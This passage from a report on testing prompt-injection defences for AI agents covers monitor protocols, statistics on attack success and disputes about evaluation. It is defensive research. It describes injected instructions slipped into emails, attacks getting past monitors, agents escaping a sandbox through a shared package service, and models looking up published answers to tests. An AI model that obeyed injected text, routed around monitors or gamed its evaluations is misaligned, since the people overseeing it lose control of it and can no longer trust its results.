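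The number of approvals also doesn't show how much each one permits. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with a ten-item to-do list. A user can approve ten separate calls, or endorse the email once and let the agent carry out the whole list. Endorsing the email is much less tiresome, but it also covers any eleventh item an attacker has added. Their approval counts come from runs without attacks and assume that a person would approve every request in a completed task. A security evaluation would also need to measure how often people approve harmful requests, as Anthropic's experiment with paid testers did.

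### More than one model, more than one team

Results from one model may not hold for another. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, a warning in the prompt reduced how often the smaller Qwen model went along with an attack only from 67% to 65%, but reduced the larger model's rate from 86% to 55%.

Comparisons between models also depend on which models the attacks were developed against. Anthropic notes that its figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro are not directly comparable with the others because that model was included in the competition that supplied the attacks. People had tuned some of those attacks to it, so it was likely to look worse than a model that nobody had attacked directly.

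Narisetty and colleagues call for independent tests because developers choose the settings, tasks and attacks for their own systems. Outsiders can also find faults in the test. CAISI's staff spent several days on AgentDojo, fixing bugs in its standard scenarios and adding attack goals it had not covered, such as running a program from an untrusted address and sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet.

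Outside evaluators have interests of their own, so it helps if they commit to an analysis in advance. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* planned 104 ordinary runs per defence on each model but completed 78. The missing runs make its utility figures less certain than intended, and the paper had to report the shortfall because the plan had been written down.

### The protocol of Narisetty and colleagues

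Narisetty and colleagues combined several of these requirements into a protocol for testing monitors. They write in their abstract that they ran "that protocol" on Progent, but they carried out only part of it.

| Part of the protocol | What they did |
|---|---|
| Test Progent, CaMeL and other systems with available code | Progent only |
| Use AgentDojo and ASB, a broader test suite | Eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings; no ASB |
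| Give the attacker knowledge of the defence and its policy | Partly: they wrote the attack with knowledge of how Progent updates its rules |
| Optimise the attack text against the monitor | No: one handwritten template |
| Forge the source of data where an attacker can influence labels | No |
| Persuade the user to endorse an action | No |
| Probe the monitor's decisions for secrets | No |
| Measure attack success | Yes, in three runs |
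| Compare utility with an undefended agent | Yes, but only under attack |
| Count requests for endorsement | No figure reported |
| Measure the monitor's overhead | Partly: about fifteen times as many model calls |

Some of the gaps follow from using Progent. It has no provenance labels, so testing forged labels would require a different target, such as CaMeL. The researchers dropped AgentDojo's travel setting because their small model kept getting stuck in very long loops there.

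Under the protocol, if monitors keep attack success near zero against a strong, optimised attacker, that is evidence that they are meaningfully stronger than the earlier defences that try to keep the model from being misled. If they fail as those defences did, researchers have been repeating the same mistake. The Progent replication used only one handwritten attack, so it doesn't support either conclusion.

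Even a complete run of the protocol would not show whether labels, classifiers and permissions work together. It covers monitors, so it does not require tests of each layer alone and in combination. It also does not set a number of attempts, weight successes by severity or require an audit of the labels.

### What no successes can show

In the browser tests of Claude Opus 5, no attack succeeded in auto mode in any of 129 scenarios. Multi-CaMeL had no successful attacks in 949 cases on each of five models. The true rates could still be above zero, and a confidence interval gives a range for them. The Wilson interval contains every rate p that is statistically compatible with the observed one. With no successes in n independent trials, p is compatible if

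p ≤ z √(p(1 − p)/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Solving for the largest such p gives

upper limit = z² / (n + z²)

For 129 scenarios this is 3.84/132.84, or about 2.9%. For 949 cases it is 3.84/952.84, or about 0.4%.

These limits assume that the test cases are a random sample of what the agent will face. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the test, while generalised accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. For attacks, the benchmark success rate was zero across the 129 scenarios, and the 2.9% limit applies to the wider population of similar scenarios.

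An attacker searches for something that works rather than picking at random from that population. An attack that succeeds every time is consistent with both limits if the sample contained nothing like it. For example, the attacks that wunderwuzzi got past auto mode were not in the browser sample.

The trials also have to be independent. The testers made ten attempts in each browser scenario, all with the same page and task, so counting the 1,290 attempts as separate trials would wrongly lower the limit to 0.3%. The 949 cases have a similar problem because they reuse the same 97 user tasks. GPT-5.5 has the same 0.4% limit without any defence, so the limit doesn't show what multi-CaMeL added for that model.

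Repeating a test on the same cases does not widen the sample. Narisetty and colleagues report 2.6% for their adaptive attack, with a standard deviation of 0.04 percentage points over three runs. The small deviation shows that the result is repeatable on the same 24 user tasks, but it doesn't measure how the rate would change with other tasks or attacks.

### From one attempt to fifteen

Anthropic's card for Opus 5 reports that attacks from Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded 0.2% of the time at one attempt and 2.0% of the time within fifteen. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the second figure would be

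1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁵ ≈ 3.0%

Rounding does not account for the gap. Even if the true rate per attempt were 0.15%, the lowest that rounds to 0.2%, the formula would give 2.2%.

The scenarios probably differ in how easy they are to attack. Suppose that one scenario in thirty has a 6% chance of success per attempt and the others have none. The average success rate across all scenarios is then 0.2% for one attempt. Within fifteen attempts, an attacker has about a 60% chance of succeeding in the weak scenario, so the average rises to 2.0%, the reported figure. Differences between scenarios always make the average lower than the simple forecast, because many of the later successes occur in scenarios that the attacker has already beaten.

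For 200 attempts, the simple formula predicts 33%, but in the invented example the rate can never exceed 3.3%. Other mixtures would fit the reported figures equally well. If the remaining scenarios had a tiny chance of success instead of none, the rate would keep rising. So nobody can work out the risk at 200 attempts from the rates at one and fifteen.

The Anthropic card has a clearer example in its tests of agents that control a computer through the screen. Attacks on Opus 5 with thinking succeeded in 0.54% of attempts, with 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. If attacks had been equally likely to succeed in every scenario, about nine scenarios would have had at least one success. Instead, all of the roughly 15 successes came from one scenario. The agent was quite vulnerable in that scenario and resisted every attempt in the other 13, but the average made it look slightly vulnerable in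 all of them.

CAISI found the same pattern at much higher rates. When it repeated each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate would have risen to almost 100%.

An attacker who learns from his failures may succeed more often than any forecast based on independent attempts would predict. A convincing evaluation would therefore measure success at the number of attempts that matters for the product. *AutoPI* does this by reporting how the share of scenarios in which its attacker succeeds varies with his budget.

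### Using a proof and a test together

A proof about a monitor can cover attacks that nobody has invented yet, but only for a system that meets the proof's assumptions. Testing is one way to find out whether a deployed system meets them.

The assumption that every action passes through the monitor is a good example. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment. The environment blocked direct connections to the internet, but the agents could use a shared service for downloading software packages. That service made outside requests on their behalf, and its shared storage let supposedly isolated runs communicate. A theorem about the blocked connections could have been correct and still not have applied to this system. Testers could have looked for the indirect route by checking what each permitted service could do, without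 tricking any model.

Other assumptions need different tests. If a proof assumes that the labels are correct, testers can compare the labels on a sample of real data with the data's actual sources. If it assumes that the agent cannot switch off the monitor, they can run a hostile program that tries to do so. If such a test fails, the theorem is still valid but does not apply to the product.

The proof can also save testing effort. Testers can check the rules by giving harmful calls directly to the monitor, as *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* did with its 33 attack variants. They can then focus their adaptive attacks on the actions the rules allow, where the proof gives no protection and a classifier may be the only defence left.

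*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that formal policies can be tightened safely, since removing a permitted action leaves every earlier prohibition in place. This is true for claims about forbidden actions but not for relative security, because Dongol showed that removing a permission can make an agent insecure by his definition. Anyone who changes a policy after testing therefore has to know which kind of claim the proof supports.

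### What remains disputed

Researchers disagree about how strong the attacker should be. Anthropic describes its adaptive tests as "deliberately permissive". Ma and colleagues keep AutoDojo's attacker ignorant of both the defence and the user's request to make the attacker more realistic. By contrast, *AttriGuard* (2026), which proposes another defence, gives its attacker a description of that defence, feedback on which calls it blocked, and 200 evaluations for each case.

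The case for assuming a weaker attacker is partly practical, since *PIPETTE* notes that the strongest automated searches can need hundreds of complete agent runs for a single task. Anthropic's argument that repeated attempts risk detection is weaker than it looks when the agent is on public sale, because an attacker can buy the same agent, practise on his own copy and send the victim only the attack that worked. He would still be handicapped by not knowing the victim's data or private policies.

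The right attacker strength for a test depends on the claim. A company estimating its likely losses needs to test against attackers like those it will meet, while a company that promises an action will never happen needs to test against the strongest attacker anyone can build. Publishing attackers' success rates at several budgets and levels of knowledge would serve both, but it would be expensive.

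A harder disagreement is over who decides which actions are legitimate. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives this power to an authorised user, administrator or developer, and denies it to outside content. But these people can disagree. Suppose a company forbids its agents to email outsiders, and an employee asks her agent to send a supplier a delivery date. If the monitor blocks the message, that is a false block by the employee's standard but correct by the company's, so the same test would give a different utility score depending on whose standard was used.

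Written rules do not remove the problem, because someone still has to translate what people want into rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes that the original wording and the formal policy should agree on every decision in every state the system can reach. It accepts that nobody can check this directly, since ordinary language is ambiguous, and that any automated check would be fallible. In most experiments, researchers avoid the issue by setting the norm themselves. That is workable if they publish their decisions, but a low attack success rate then shows only that the agent followed their norm.

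There is also no agreement on whether test data should be public. Public data let CAISI find AgentDojo's bugs and release corrections, and it lets outsiders repeat a result. But developers can train on published attacks, and agents with internet access may look up the answers. Hamin and Edelman report that models did this on hacking exercises by searching for published walkthroughs. Keeping tests secret avoids both problems, but readers then have to trust whoever holds them. Anthropic states that its models never see its 129 browser scenarios during training, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

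The organisers of Gray Swan's competition on planted text published the test environment but only 95 of the attacks, all of which had worked on the open model Qwen and on none of the closed models. They gave each developer the attacks on its own models, and gave the British and American institutes the full set. CAISI plans to use the attacks it received to improve its own security tests. This arrangement lets someone other than the developers examine the most dangerous attacks without making them public, but independent researchers still cannot reproduce the results for the closed models.
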